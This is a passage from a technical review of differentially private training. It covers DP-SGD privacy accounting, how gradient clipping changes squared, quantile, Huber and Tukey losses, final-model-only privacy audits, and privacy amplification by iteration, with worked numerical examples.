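The privacy calculation does not depend on the loss. For example, in a linear model with C = 1, a record with ‖x‖ = 1 and a residual of 1,000 has a gradient of norm 1,000 under the squared loss, 1 under the absolute loss and 0 under Tukey's loss with a threshold below 1,000. Clipping reduces the first norm to 1, so all three are within the limit. The guarantee is ε ≈ 2 for all three losses, and it would be the same for a deep ReLU network. The fitted models can still differ greatly, partly because clipping biases the average gradient.

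If neighbouring datasets are defined by replacing a record, the sum can change by 2C, which doubles μ to 1 and raises ε to about 4.4. This weaker guarantee still limits the effect of one record far more than exact minimisation did in the two-valley example, where replacing one record moved the minimiser from one valley to the other. If DP-SGD with these settings ends in the right-hand valley with probability 0.5 on one dataset, it does so with probability at most 0.84 on a neighbouring dataset.

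Random sampling makes it possible to train for many steps and still have a meaningful privacy guarantee. Abadi and colleagues' 10,000 steps at σ = 4 had ε = 1.26 with 1% batches. With full batches, the same steps would have μ = 25, and Dong and colleagues consider even μ = 6 to give almost no privacy.

Abadi and colleagues also showed that networks could learn under these limits. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, with δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 98.3% for the same kind of network trained without privacy.

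### Deep regression with quantile and Huber losses

*Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Ge, Huang and Wu, 2026) treats robust losses in deep networks most directly. "M-regression" means fitting a function by minimising an average loss, such as the squared, quantile or Huber loss. Here the function is a deep ReLU network, and the algorithm uses a fixed choice of subgradient wherever the loss or the network is not differentiable.

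Their training method is a close relative of DP-SGD. At each step it draws a batch of exactly b records, averages their gradients after clipping them at a threshold τ, and updates the parameters by

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηₖ · (average clipped gradient) + √(2ηₖ/γ) · (standard Gaussian noise).

A smaller γ means more noise. In DP-SGD, the noise in the update shrinks in proportion to the step size ηₖ, while here it shrinks only in proportion to √ηₖ, so smaller steps are noisier relative to the gradient.

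Ge and colleagues define neighbours by replacement. Replacing one record moves the average clipped gradient by at most 2τ/b, so an update has μₖ = τ√(2γηₖ)/b if the record is certain to be in the batch. Their privacy theorem strengthens each step for sampling at rate b/n and then composes all K steps. The result is exact for any finite dataset, in the sense that it follows the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections without approximating it. It assumes nothing about the shape of the loss. When the batches are a vanishing share of the data and the individual steps are private enough, the total approaches

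μ = (τ/n) · √(2γ · Σηₖ).

Privacy thus depends on the sum of the step sizes, not the number of steps. Ge and colleagues conclude that their method can run for many more steps than conventional DP-SGD at the same μ. This is true if the step sizes shrink, but the extra steps are small and noisy, and the cap on the sum of all step sizes stays the same. DP-SGD could follow the same schedule if its noise multiplier rose as the step size fell.

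The accuracy theorem asks for much more. It supposes that the true regression function is smooth of order s, roughly meaning that it has s bounded derivatives. This is smoothness of the function to be learned, and the loss may still have kinks. With m input features and a network of suitable size, the expected loss of the trained network exceeds that of the true function by an amount of order

n^(−2s/(2s+m)),

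up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for such functions. For s = 2 and m = 4 it is 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the excess.

This rate further requires the variance of the excess loss to shrink along with its average, which Ge and colleagues verify for squared, quantile and Huber losses under suitable assumptions on the data. The training loss must also be within order p/n of its global minimum, where p is the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues assume this without proving it. The assumption resembles the optimisation oracle that Neel and co-authors needed, except that its failure here would reduce accuracy without affecting privacy.

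The last condition is that γG grows no faster than a power of log n. Here G is the sum, over all steps, of the step size times the square of the largest gradient coordinate. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy setting does not ensure this condition. Clipping alone guarantees only that γG is at most μ²n²/2, which is two million for μ = 1 and n = 2,000 records.

Their simulations first tested how noise affects prediction. In a sparse linear regression with a non-convex penalty, moderate noise helped training escape a poor solution, while with a convex penalty any noise increased the error. They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units for quantile regression at levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and with the Huber loss. At level 0.2, small amounts of noise left the test loss about the same or slightly lower over 100 repetitions. The largest amount, γ⁻¹ = 0.0005, raised it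 in all six combinations of sample size and input dimension.

The simulation that measures privacy uses the squared loss and 20 features. Its labels contain noise of standard deviation 1, so no predictor can have a root-mean-square error below 1. At γ⁻¹ = 0.0001, clipped training reached an error of 1.838 with 3,000 records, 1.596 with 4,000 and 1.500 with 5,000. Multiplying the variance of the privacy noise by five reduced μ but raised the error above 2.2 at every sample size.

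Ge and colleagues also used clipped training on two real datasets. In ACTG-175, which comes from an HIV treatment trial, the network predicts a patient's CD4 cell count after about 20 weeks. For MNIST, they trained a convolutional network on 3,000 of the 60,000 training images. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

| Dataset | Training records | Parameters | Measure | No noise | Less noise | More noise |
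|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTG-175 | 1,925 | 545 | error | 0.7491 | 0.7464 | 0.7466 |
| MNIST subset | 3,000 | 299,306 | accuracy | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

The noise levels γ⁻¹ were 0.000083 and 0.000138 for ACTG-175, and 0.000021 and 0.000035 for MNIST. At each dataset's higher noise level, the paper's asymptotic formula gives μ = 1 after about 13,000 steps on ACTG-175 and about 5,800 on MNIST. By the conversion above, μ = 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

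The drop in accuracy is small, but it reflects only the effect of the noise, because the noise-free runs also clip their gradients. The MNIST network has about 100 times as many parameters as training images, whereas the accuracy theorem requires far fewer parameters than records, so the theorem cannot explain that result. The privacy theorem covers all of these networks and would also cover networks trained with a quantile or Huber loss. The experiments do not measure how accurate a clipped, private network is when trained with one of those losses.

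### If only the final model is public

Composition covers an attacker who sees every intermediate model, but most developers publish only the last one, so the proof may overstate their privacy loss. A tighter bound would be useful because accurate models have needed a large ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 2022 summary of private training on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the best accuracy was only 60% at ε ≈ 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. At ε = 8, the definition allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 3,000.

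Yu and colleagues point out that the stronger assumption permits the release of every noisy gradient, as in federated learning, where many devices train a model together. Ge and colleagues also rely on it, because their predictions average the networks from the last 10% or 20% of training, and a guarantee for the final model alone would not cover that average.

In the worked example, keeping the intermediate steps secret does not improve privacy. The model is linear with one parameter, the loss is the absolute loss, and C = 1. Record z has x = 1 and a very large label, and every other record has x = 0, so only z has a non-zero gradient. Because z's label is so large, z pushes the parameter in the same direction at each of the 100 steps if it is present. In units of one push, the final parameter moves by 100, and the accumulated noise has standard deviation 20 × √100 = 200. The ratio of movement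 to noise is 0.5, so the final parameter alone reveals as much about z as the proof allows for the whole sequence.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) found the same for neural networks by auditing. Auditors train a model many times with and without a planted record and measure how well an attacker can tell the two cases apart, which gives a lower bound on ε. In this paper, the attacker chooses the planted record's gradients directly, before training starts, and sees only the final model. When these gradients were included in every step, the lower bound matched the composition bound.

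When the gradients entered only some steps, the result depended on the batch size. With large batches relative to the noise, the attacker could still reach the bound by also designing the loss surface. With small batches, the attacker fell short of the bound, which Cebere and colleagues take as strong evidence that secrecy improves privacy in that case, though less than for convex losses.

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) gives a counterexample showing that no general theorem can tighten the privacy bound for every loss when only the final model is released. In this construction, each gradient measures how strongly the previous noisy step points to the extra record's presence. It adds this evidence to a running total in the higher digits of the parameter, where the noise is too small to disturb it. To keep clipping from erasing the total, the construction spreads it over ten billion records,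 each contributing a tiny part. The final parameter then holds nearly all the evidence available to an observer of every step. Annamalai audited this loss at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, and the final model leaked as much as the composition bound permits.

Such a loss is non-convex and highly artificial, and Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary losses, such as the cross-entropy of a ReLU network, could leak as much. Audits alone can't settle this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that audits of the final model typically rely on pathological datasets, which can make the model useless. But Modi and colleagues report nearly tight results even with planted images and access to only the final model.

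Modi and colleagues also show that a low audit result can mislead. They add a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious records during training, and prove that it leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged. Yet the filter brought the audited ε close to zero on a range of existing tests. Either filtered training is more private than the guarantee implies, or the tests miss some of the leakage, and Modi and colleagues do not claim to know which. A developer who keeps the intermediate models secret can therefore promise only the composition bound, unless a theorem about the final model applies to the loss being used. The theorem in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) requires the loss to be strongly convex and smooth.

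## What clipping does to a robust loss

DP-SGD is private for any loss because it clips each record's gradient, but clipping also changes what the training minimises. In a generalised linear model with a convex loss, clipped training minimises a different convex loss, but in a neural network there may be no such loss. A neural network still needs clipping when its loss is robust.

### From squared loss to Huber loss

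Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021) worked out the effect of clipping for generalised linear models in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*. In these models, a record's loss for a fixed label is f(θ·x), where f is a convex function of one number.

1. The gradient is f′(θ·x)x. It lies along x for every θ, and its norm is |f′(θ·x)|·‖x‖.
2. Clipping at C keeps the direction and limits the norm to C. This is the same as limiting the slope f′ to the range from −C/‖x‖ to C/‖x‖.
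3. Because f is convex, f′ never decreases. A non-decreasing function with its extremes cut off is still non-decreasing, so it is the derivative of another convex function g.
4. The clipped gradient is therefore the gradient of g(θ·x). The function g matches f where the slope of f is within the limits and continues as a straight line beyond them.

The argument also covers kinks, with subgradients in place of gradients. For the squared loss, g is the Huber loss with threshold C/‖x‖.

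At θ = 0, a record with x = (3, 4) and label 10 has a residual of 10, so its squared-loss gradient is −10·(3, 4) = (−30, −40), with norm 50. Clipping to norm C = 5 shrinks the gradient to (−3, −4). The Huber loss with threshold C/‖x‖ = 5/5 = 1 has slope 1 at a residual of 10, which gives the same gradient, −1·(3, 4). A second record with x = (0.3, 0.4) and the same label has a threshold of 5/0.5 = 10. Its squared-loss gradient has norm 5, so clipping does not change it.

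The ordinary Huber loss uses one threshold for all records, and its gradient can still be large when x is large. Clipping lowers the threshold for records with large features, much as the weights in Avella-Medina's estimator do, so it needs no separate bound on the features. The other losses change as follows, with k = C/‖x‖.

| Original loss | Loss after clipping |
|---|---|
| Squared | Huber with threshold k |
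| Huber with threshold h | Huber with the smaller of h and k |
| Absolute | absolute, multiplied by k if k < 1 |
| Hinge | hinge, multiplied by k if k < 1 |
| Quantile at level τ | slopes of at most k on each side, which can change the level |
| Tukey | slope of at most k, still zero for far outliers |

Clipping requires the most care with the quantile loss because it can change which quantile the model estimates. At level 0.9, the loss has slopes of 0.9 and −0.1. If every record has ‖x‖ = 1 and C = 0.5, clipping reduces the first slope to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, so the model estimates the quantile at level 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. At C = 0.1, the two slopes have equal size, and a model meant to predict the 90th percentile predicts the median instead. This shift cannot be detected from the privacy guarantee.

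*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) proves that clipping also preserves smoothness in these models. Strong convexity survives if it comes from the penalty and the algorithm clips only the gradient of the data loss, as Romijnders and Koskela do. Curvature from the data loss can disappear, because the clipped loss is linear beyond the clipping threshold.

### How far clipping moves the minimiser

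Clipping can greatly change the minimiser even when the loss is already robust. Suppose two thirds of the records have x = 1 and label 1,000, and the rest have x = 3 and label 0. If the model predicts θx and uses the absolute loss, the minimiser is θ = 0, because each record in the smaller group has a gradient three times as large. Clipping at C = 1 makes all the gradients equal in size, so the larger group determines the minimiser, which becomes θ = 1,000.

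Song and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression. In their dataset, two thirds of the records have x = ½ and label 1, and one third have x = 1 and label −1. The true minimiser is θ = 0, where the records' gradients of −¼ and ½ average to zero over the dataset. For any C below ¼, clipping moves the minimiser to 2 ln(1/C − 1). At C = 0.1 this is about 4.4, and the average loss rises from 0.69 to 1.54. The model then gives the wrong label a probability of almost 99% at x = 1. More data does not help, because the shift depends on the proportions of the records, not their number.

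Clipping can also remove the minimiser. If two records each have the loss −θ and a third has ½θ², the total loss is lowest at θ = 2. With C = 1, the third record's clipped gradient is at most 1, while the other two gradients sum to −2, so gradient descent increases θ without limit.

In *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) set the threshold so that clipping rarely happens on well-behaved data. When outliers do cause clipping, they accept that the target changes. Their confidence intervals then cover the minimiser of the roughly Huberised loss, which generally differs from the least-squares solution.

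The size of the bias depends on how widely the records' gradients vary. At a stationary point of the original objective, the gradients average to zero. Clipping shortens every gradient longer than C, so the average may no longer be zero. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) proves that the average of the clipped gradients has norm at most σ²/C, where σ² is the mean squared norm of the gradients before clipping. This bound can be loose. In the logistic example with C = 0.4, it is 0.31, while the actual norm is 0.033. If the gradients are spread symmetrically around zero, the clipped gradients also average to zero, and there is no bias at that point.

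A larger clipping threshold C reduces the bias but increases the privacy noise in proportion. Heavy-tailed gradients, whose variance may be infinite, worsen this trade-off. A lemma in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) gives a bound on the bias at a stationary point that shrinks like 1/C^(α−1) when only moments up to order α are finite, for some α between 1 and 2. At α = 1.5, halving the bound requires quadrupling C, which also quadruples the noise.

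Some methods choose C during training, for example as a fixed quantile of the current gradient norms. This does not remove the bias. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) illustrates the problem with two quadratic losses. Suppose 60% of records have the loss ½(θ + 1)² and 40% have ½θ². The minimiser is −0.6. If C is always the median gradient norm, the smaller group can never pull harder per record than the larger one, and θ settles at −1. (The paper's formula gives −1.5, which cannot be right, because both gradients there push θ back to the right.)

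*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) controls this bias by changing the quantile during training. The quantile also determines the noise scale, so the user still has to trade bias against noise.

### In a network there may be no loss to minimise

The derivation for linear models requires each record's gradient to lie along a fixed vector x. In most other models, the gradient's direction changes with the parameters. Clipping then shortens the gradient by different amounts at different parameter values, and the clipped vectors may not be the gradient of any function.

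Song and colleagues prove that clipping can produce a vector field that is not the gradient of any smooth function, even for softmax classification with three or more classes, which is a convex problem. Suppose one record has x = 1 and belongs to the first of three classes, with class scores θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The gradient of the loss is (p₁ − 1, p₂, p₃), where the p's are the predicted probabilities. Since p₁ − 1 = −(p₂ + p₃), the gradient's direction depends only on the ratio of p₂ to p₃, which θ₁ does not affect. Where clipping fixes the norm at C, the second component of the clipped gradient therefore does not change with θ₁, but the first component changes with θ₂. These two rates of change would have to be equal if the clipped gradient were the gradient of a smooth function.

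A closed loop also shows the failure, because the changes in a function's value around it must add up to zero. Around the rectangle with θ₁ between 0 and 1 and θ₂ between 0 and ln 9, with C = 0.5 and θ₃ = 0, the changes implied by the clipped gradient have a sum of magnitude about 0.038, so no function can have that gradient. Clipping each class's part of the gradient separately does not solve the problem.

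A network with one output and a robust loss fails the same test. In the earlier example with two weights in sequence and the loss |1 − ab|, the gradient for ab < 1 is −(b, a). When clipping reduces the gradient's norm to C, the two rates of change are proportional to a² and b², which differ unless the weights have equal size.

In *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study when combining gradients preserves monotonicity, the inequality that characterises gradients of convex losses. An update direction F is monotone if ⟨F(θ) − F(ω), θ − ω⟩ ≥ 0 for all θ and ω. They prove that, with two or more parameters, a rule for combining gradients preserves monotonicity for every set of convex losses only if the rule is a weighted sum with fixed non-negative weights, plus a constant. Clipping is not such a rule, so it can break monotonicity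 even when every loss is convex. They describe the result for linear models as an exception, which holds because each gradient stays parallel to its data vector.

Two convex losses are enough to show the effect:

- ½θ₁² + θ₁ + 2θ₂
- −θ₁ − 2θ₂

With a penalty of strength Λ = 0.01, the average objective has its minimiser at (0, 0), which is still the only stationary point after clipping at C = 1. At (1, 3), the clipped gradients average to (0.13, −0.09), and adding the penalty's gradient gives (0.14, −0.06). A step in the opposite direction raises θ₂ and increases the distance from (0, 0), whatever the step size. Training from (1, 3) with small steps therefore moves away from (0, 0) before eventually reaching it.

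This does not affect DP-SGD's privacy proof, but it can break stability proofs like the one for the bolt-on method, even when every loss is convex and smooth. In this example, a run at (0, 0) stays there while a run at (1, 3) moves further away.

### Why a robust loss cannot replace clipping

If a robust loss already limits each record's pull, clipping might seem redundant. In a linear model with bounded features it is. In a network with prediction f(θ; x), the gradient of one record's loss is

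−ψ(r) · ∇f(θ; x),

where ψ is the derivative of the loss and r is the residual. A robust loss bounds ψ(r). Nothing bounds the other factor, which depends on the weights.

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden units and the input x = (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1. The first unit has input weights w = (3, 4) and output weight v = 2. Its input is w·x = 5, so it contributes 10 to the prediction. The second unit has a negative input and outputs 0, so the network predicts f(x) = 10. The derivative of f with respect to v is 5, and the derivative with respect to w is 2x = (1.2, 1.6). The other derivatives are zero, so ‖∇f‖ = √29, or about 5.4.

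With the absolute loss, this record's gradient has norm 5.4 whether the residual is 100 or 0.01. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the norm to 54. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 raises it to 50, even though every prediction stays the same.

Someone who relied on the loss's Lipschitz constant of 1 and skipped clipping would therefore add too little noise. In the earlier example of 100 full-batch steps with noise of standard deviation 20, a gradient of norm 1 gave μ = 0.5 and ε ≈ 2. If this record's gradient had norm 5.4 at every step, μ would be 2.7 and ε about 14.5. Larger weights would increase the gradient norm, and therefore ε, without limit.

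So the network needs clipping, which removes much of the difference between the losses. After clipping at C = 1, the record's gradient has the following norm.

| Residual | Squared | Absolute | Huber, k = 1 | Tukey, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For a given residual, the losses' non-zero gradients all point the same way. Clipping starts at a residual of about 0.19, before the Huber loss departs from the squared loss, so the two give identical updates here for every residual. Private training with the squared loss already limits the influence of large residuals. The absolute loss differs mainly at small residuals, where its gradient does not shrink. Of these losses, only Tukey's ignores the distant outlier, because its gradient there is zero and clipping does not change it.

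### Networks that do not need clipping

The network's architecture can bound the second factor. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) train networks whose layers all have a known Lipschitz constant. Their method requires that the loss be Lipschitz in the network's output, that every input have norm at most X₀, and that the algorithm project the weights after each step back to a set that respects the layers' limits. The projection is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

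The algorithm then calculates a bound on the gradient in two passes. A forward pass bounds the size of the input to each layer. A backward pass starts from the loss's constant L and multiplies by each layer's Lipschitz constant in turn. The gradient for one layer's weights is at most the product of these two bounds. For D linear layers without biases, each with constant K and with activations such as ReLU between them, the whole gradient has norm at most

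L · X₀ · K^(D−1) · √D.

With ten layers and L = X₀ = 1, the bound is 3.2 for K = 1, about 1,600 for K = 2 and 0.006 for K = ½. Béthune and colleagues use K = 1 because a large bound requires too much noise and a small one means the network barely responds to its input.

In such a network, the robust loss does contribute to the privacy proof. The absolute, quantile, Huber and hinge losses meet the first requirement, but the squared loss meets it only if the labels are also bounded.

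The noise is scaled to the largest possible gradient throughout training, but the actual gradients usually shrink as the fit improves. Béthune and colleagues therefore favour layers that preserve the norm of the gradient, and note that the best loss for this purpose would have a slope of constant size. The absolute loss has this property for regression. For classification, they also clip the gradient at the network's output, which takes much less computation than clipping the gradient for all the weights. Very strong clipping there has the same effect as replacing the loss with a linear one, so they set the threshold no lower than the 90th percentile.

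On nine tabular datasets, their method had a higher area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases) than DP-SGD on two, tied on one and scored lower on six. Most of the differences were small. The largest were a gain from 66.8 to 75.1 on a dataset of 1,187 records and a loss from 90.0 to 82.2 on one of 32,950. The comparison leaves out the privacy loss from tuning. The stated ε was also calculated for independent sampling, but the code shuffles the records, a mismatch also present in Abadi and co-authors' experiments. By their own account, the method replaces a bias in the optimiser with a bias in the set of functions that the network can represent.

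More recently, Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, also keep clipping and try to reduce its bias. They note that existing remedies may need specialised architectures or extra tuning. They replace the ball used in ordinary clipping with a region that allows longer gradients in directions where gradients tend to be large. Their method adds more noise in those directions and less in others, so the total noise variance stays the same. It estimates the region's shape from earlier noisy gradients, which uses no additional privacy budget.

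On nine image and text tasks with ε between 2 and 8, accuracy was 0.06 to 1.3 percentage points higher than with DP-SGD. Several of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The bias from a ball-shaped region was probably either modest on these tasks or only partly removed.

### Corrupted labels

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) found in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping each record's gradient generally does not protect a classifier from wrong labels. They too show that clipping one record's gradient in a linear model amounts to Huberising its loss. The Huberised loss is still convex, so a badly misclassified record keeps its full influence on the gradient, however implausible its label is. They prove that, for some perfectly separable data, flipping labels at random makes the best linear classifier under a Huberised loss no better than guessing.

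Their remedy is to clip a different part of the gradient. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and its derivative with respect to p is −1/p. They cap the size of this derivative at τ and leave the derivative of p with respect to the model's score unchanged. For two classes and p below 1/τ, the slope of the loss with respect to the score then has size τp(1 − p), compared with 1 − p for ordinary cross-entropy. At τ = 2 and p = 0.01, the two values are 0.02 and 0.99. A record whose label has a very low probability under the model therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, as with Tukey's loss.

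They tested this by giving a share of the training images random wrong labels. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | With gradient clipping | With their modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |

The experiment clipped the average gradient of each batch, whereas DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately and adds noise, so the table is only indirect evidence about private training. The theory for linear models is more relevant because it covers per-record clipping, which DP-SGD uses at any batch size. Menon and colleagues caution that failures on real data and with non-linear models are unlikely to be as bad as in their worst case.

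Later work on label noise accepts the result and clips other quantities. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the norm of the network's output scores, and *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) builds on clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities. Neither bounds the gradient with respect to the weights of an ordinary network, so a developer who wants both privacy and resistance to wrong labels has to combine a modified loss with DP-SGD's clipping.

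Clipping each record's gradient does help with a different problem, heavy-tailed gradients. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) uses it without privacy noise. The resulting estimate of the average gradient becomes more accurate as the batch grows, even if the gradients have infinite variance. The method also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 better than ordinary SGD or clipping the batch's average gradient.

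Their method avoids a permanent bias by raising the clipping threshold from one record in the batch to the next. Doing this in DP-SGD would require more privacy noise, because the noise would have to be scaled to the largest threshold. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the last threshold in a batch of 1,000 is 100 times the first. With one fixed threshold, DP-SGD adds less noise, but its bias does not shrink as the batch grows.

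## Releasing only the final model: guarantees that still need smoothness or convexity

Keeping the intermediate models secret can improve on DP-SGD's composition bound only if a record's influence fades between its last use and the end of training. When a record enters only some of the steps, whether its influence fades depends on how the remaining steps change a small difference between two runs, which in turn depends on the shape of the loss. The composition proof requires no assumptions about that shape.

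### How later noise hides an early difference

*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) analyses noisy SGD that visits each of n records once and publishes only the final parameters. Each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to one record's gradient, multiplies the result by the step size η, and subtracts it from the parameters. The loss must be convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth, with η ≤ 2/β. Neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record.

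They measure privacy by the Rényi divergence of order α, a rescaled version of the quantity in the moments accountant. For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means a distance s apart, it equals αs²/(2σ²). Most of the bounds below have the form αR, and if such a bound holds for every α > 1, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε = R + 2√(R ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the replaced record comes up at step t, so that m = n + 1 − t noisy steps remain, including that one.

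1. At step t, the two runs move apart by at most 2ηL.
2. Every later step uses the same record in both runs, so, as in the bolt-on method, it cannot increase the distance between them.
3. The m doses of noise can therefore share the work, each hiding a distance of 2ηL/m. The noise in an update has standard deviation ησ, so each share costs α(2ηL/m)²/(2η²σ²) = 2αL²/(σ²m²).
4. Adding up the m shares gives 2αL²/(σ²m).

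The privacy loss from hiding a distance with noise grows with the square of the distance, so splitting the distance evenly over m steps divides the total loss by m. If an observer saw the model right after step t, only one step's noise would hide the difference, so the argument requires that only the final model be released.

With n = 10,000, L = 1, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the last record has ε ≈ 2.5, the same as under composition. A record in the middle has ε ≈ 0.034, and the first has ε ≈ 0.024. The order of the records need not be secret, whereas the choice of random batches must be.

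The worst case over all records is still 2.5, so the standard guarantee has not improved. Feldman and colleagues propose, as one remedy, finishing training on public records. If the last 100 records are public, 101 noisy steps protect even the last private record, and the guarantee for everyone falls to ε ≈ 0.24.

### What a kink does to the argument

Step 2 carries the whole proof, and it needs both convexity and smoothness. Let u and v be the parameters in the two runs, and let g = ∇f(u) − ∇f(v) for the shared loss f. After a gradient step, the squared distance between the runs is

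‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨g, u − v⟩ + η²‖g‖².

For a convex, β-smooth loss, ⟨g, u − v⟩ is at least ‖g‖²/β. When η ≤ 2/β, the middle term is therefore at least as large in magnitude as the last one, so the distance cannot grow.

When u and v are on opposite sides of a kink, g stays large however close they are. For the loss |w| with step size 1, the slopes at 0.1 and −0.1 are 1 and −1, so one step moves these points to −0.9 and 0.9. The distance between them grows from 0.2 to 1.8. The formula gives the same squared distance, 0.04 − 0.8 + 4 = 3.24 = 1.8². Starting points closer to zero end up even further apart.

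With the Huber loss with threshold 1, the gradient step moves both points to 0. The loss's second derivative jumps at the threshold, but the proof requires only a continuous slope. The Huber loss therefore qualifies for every step size up to 2 in a linear model with features of norm at most 1.

For the absolute loss, the guarantee itself fails, not just the proof, as a small example shows. Suppose each batch contains 1,000 records, the step size is 1, and the noise added to the sum of gradients has standard deviation 1, so the noise in each update has standard deviation 0.001. The model is linear with one parameter w, which starts at 0.

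1. In the first batch, one record has x = 1 and label 1,000, or −1,000 in the neighbouring dataset. The other 999 have x = 0. The record moves w by 0.001 up or down, and after the noise w lies on the matching side of zero with probability 84%.
2. In the second batch, every record has x = 1 and label 0. The average gradient is 1 if w is positive and −1 if it is negative, so w jumps to about −1 or about 1.
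3. Another 998 batches have x = 0 throughout. They add only noise, with a total standard deviation of about 0.03.

The sign of the final w still shows whether w was positive or negative after the first batch. Someone who sees only the published model can guess the record's label correctly 84% of the time, the same rate as someone who saw w right after the first batch. If the loss were convex and smooth, with a step size within the limit, R would be 0.002 after these 1,000 steps and nobody could guess correctly more than 52% of the time. With the Huber loss, the second batch returns w to 0 and erases the record's influence.

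The quantile and hinge losses have the same defect. The example relies on a batch that is large compared with the noise, because the jump in the gradient at the kink must be big enough to persist through all the later training steps.

Smoothing the loss restores the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues average the loss over Gaussian perturbations of the parameters with standard deviation λ. This makes an L-Lipschitz convex loss L/λ-smooth and changes its value by at most Lλ√d, where d is the number of parameters. With L = 1, a step size of 0.1 needs λ = 0.05, which can change the loss by up to 0.5 for 100 parameters and up to 50 for a million.

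For a generalised linear model, it is enough to smooth the loss as a function of the prediction. The absolute loss then changes by at most 0.04 at the same λ, for any d. Rounding the kink more sharply used up more of ε in objective perturbation, but here it only limits the step size.

### Bounds that stop growing

One pass over the data is often too little training. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, consider any number of steps T, with convex, smooth, L-Lipschitz losses and η ≤ 2/β as before. They also project the parameters after each step onto a convex region of diameter D. With noise of standard deviation σ on the average gradient, they prove that, up to a constant factor,

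R = (L²/(n²σ²)) · min{T, Dn/(Lη)}.

The privacy loss grows with T as composition predicts, then stops growing. A matching lower bound, proved under mild conditions on the parameters, shows that the stopping point is not an artifact of the analysis. Two runs that differ in one record move apart by about ηL/n per step on average, so they need roughly Dn/(Lη) steps to reach opposite ends of the region.

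The proof analyzes only the last Dn/(Lη) steps, using the fact that the two runs are at most D apart when those steps begin. Composition bounds the privacy loss from the record's use during those steps, and the sharing argument above bounds the loss from the starting distance D. The lower bound compares two random walks on an interval, one of them slightly biased.

Strong convexity makes the ceiling much lower, because each step then shrinks the distance between runs by a fixed factor. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the factor as the larger of |1 − ηΛ| and |1 − ηβ|, for an objective with strong convexity Λ and smoothness β. Ye and Shokri, in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, start from a 2021 result by Chourasia and co-authors. For full batches and η < 2/(Λ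 + β), it reads

R = (S²/(Λσ²n²)) · (1 − e^(−ΛηT/2)).

Here S is the most that replacing one record can change the sum of gradients, and each update adds noise of variance 2ησ². The region no longer has to be bounded. The privacy loss never exceeds the composition bound for 4/(Λη) steps, however long training runs.

Replacing n with the batch size b gives a valid bound for small batches, but it is often looser than the bound from composition. Ye and Shokri tighten it by also counting the noise from batches that do not contain the record. For records in the first batch of each pass, their bound is lower by a factor of about n/b.

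All these theorems assume a bounded gradient instead of enforcing one by clipping. They still apply to generalised linear models trained with clipping, because the clipped gradients are the gradients of another convex, smooth loss. In *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, Chien and Li (2024) leave open whether, in general, a clipped gradient step on a convex, smooth loss can move two points further apart. They suspect that ruling this out needs extra assumptions.

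In the previous section's example, clipped steps on two convex, smooth losses moved a run at (1, 3) away from one at (0, 0). The first loss alone is enough to separate them, because the second has the same gradient everywhere and so shifts both runs equally.

### Dropping convexity

Altschuler and Talwar write that convexity "appears to be essential" for a bound that stops growing. Their reason is that gradient steps drive neighbouring points apart on the ridge between two valleys, which is also why output perturbation failed in the two-valley example.

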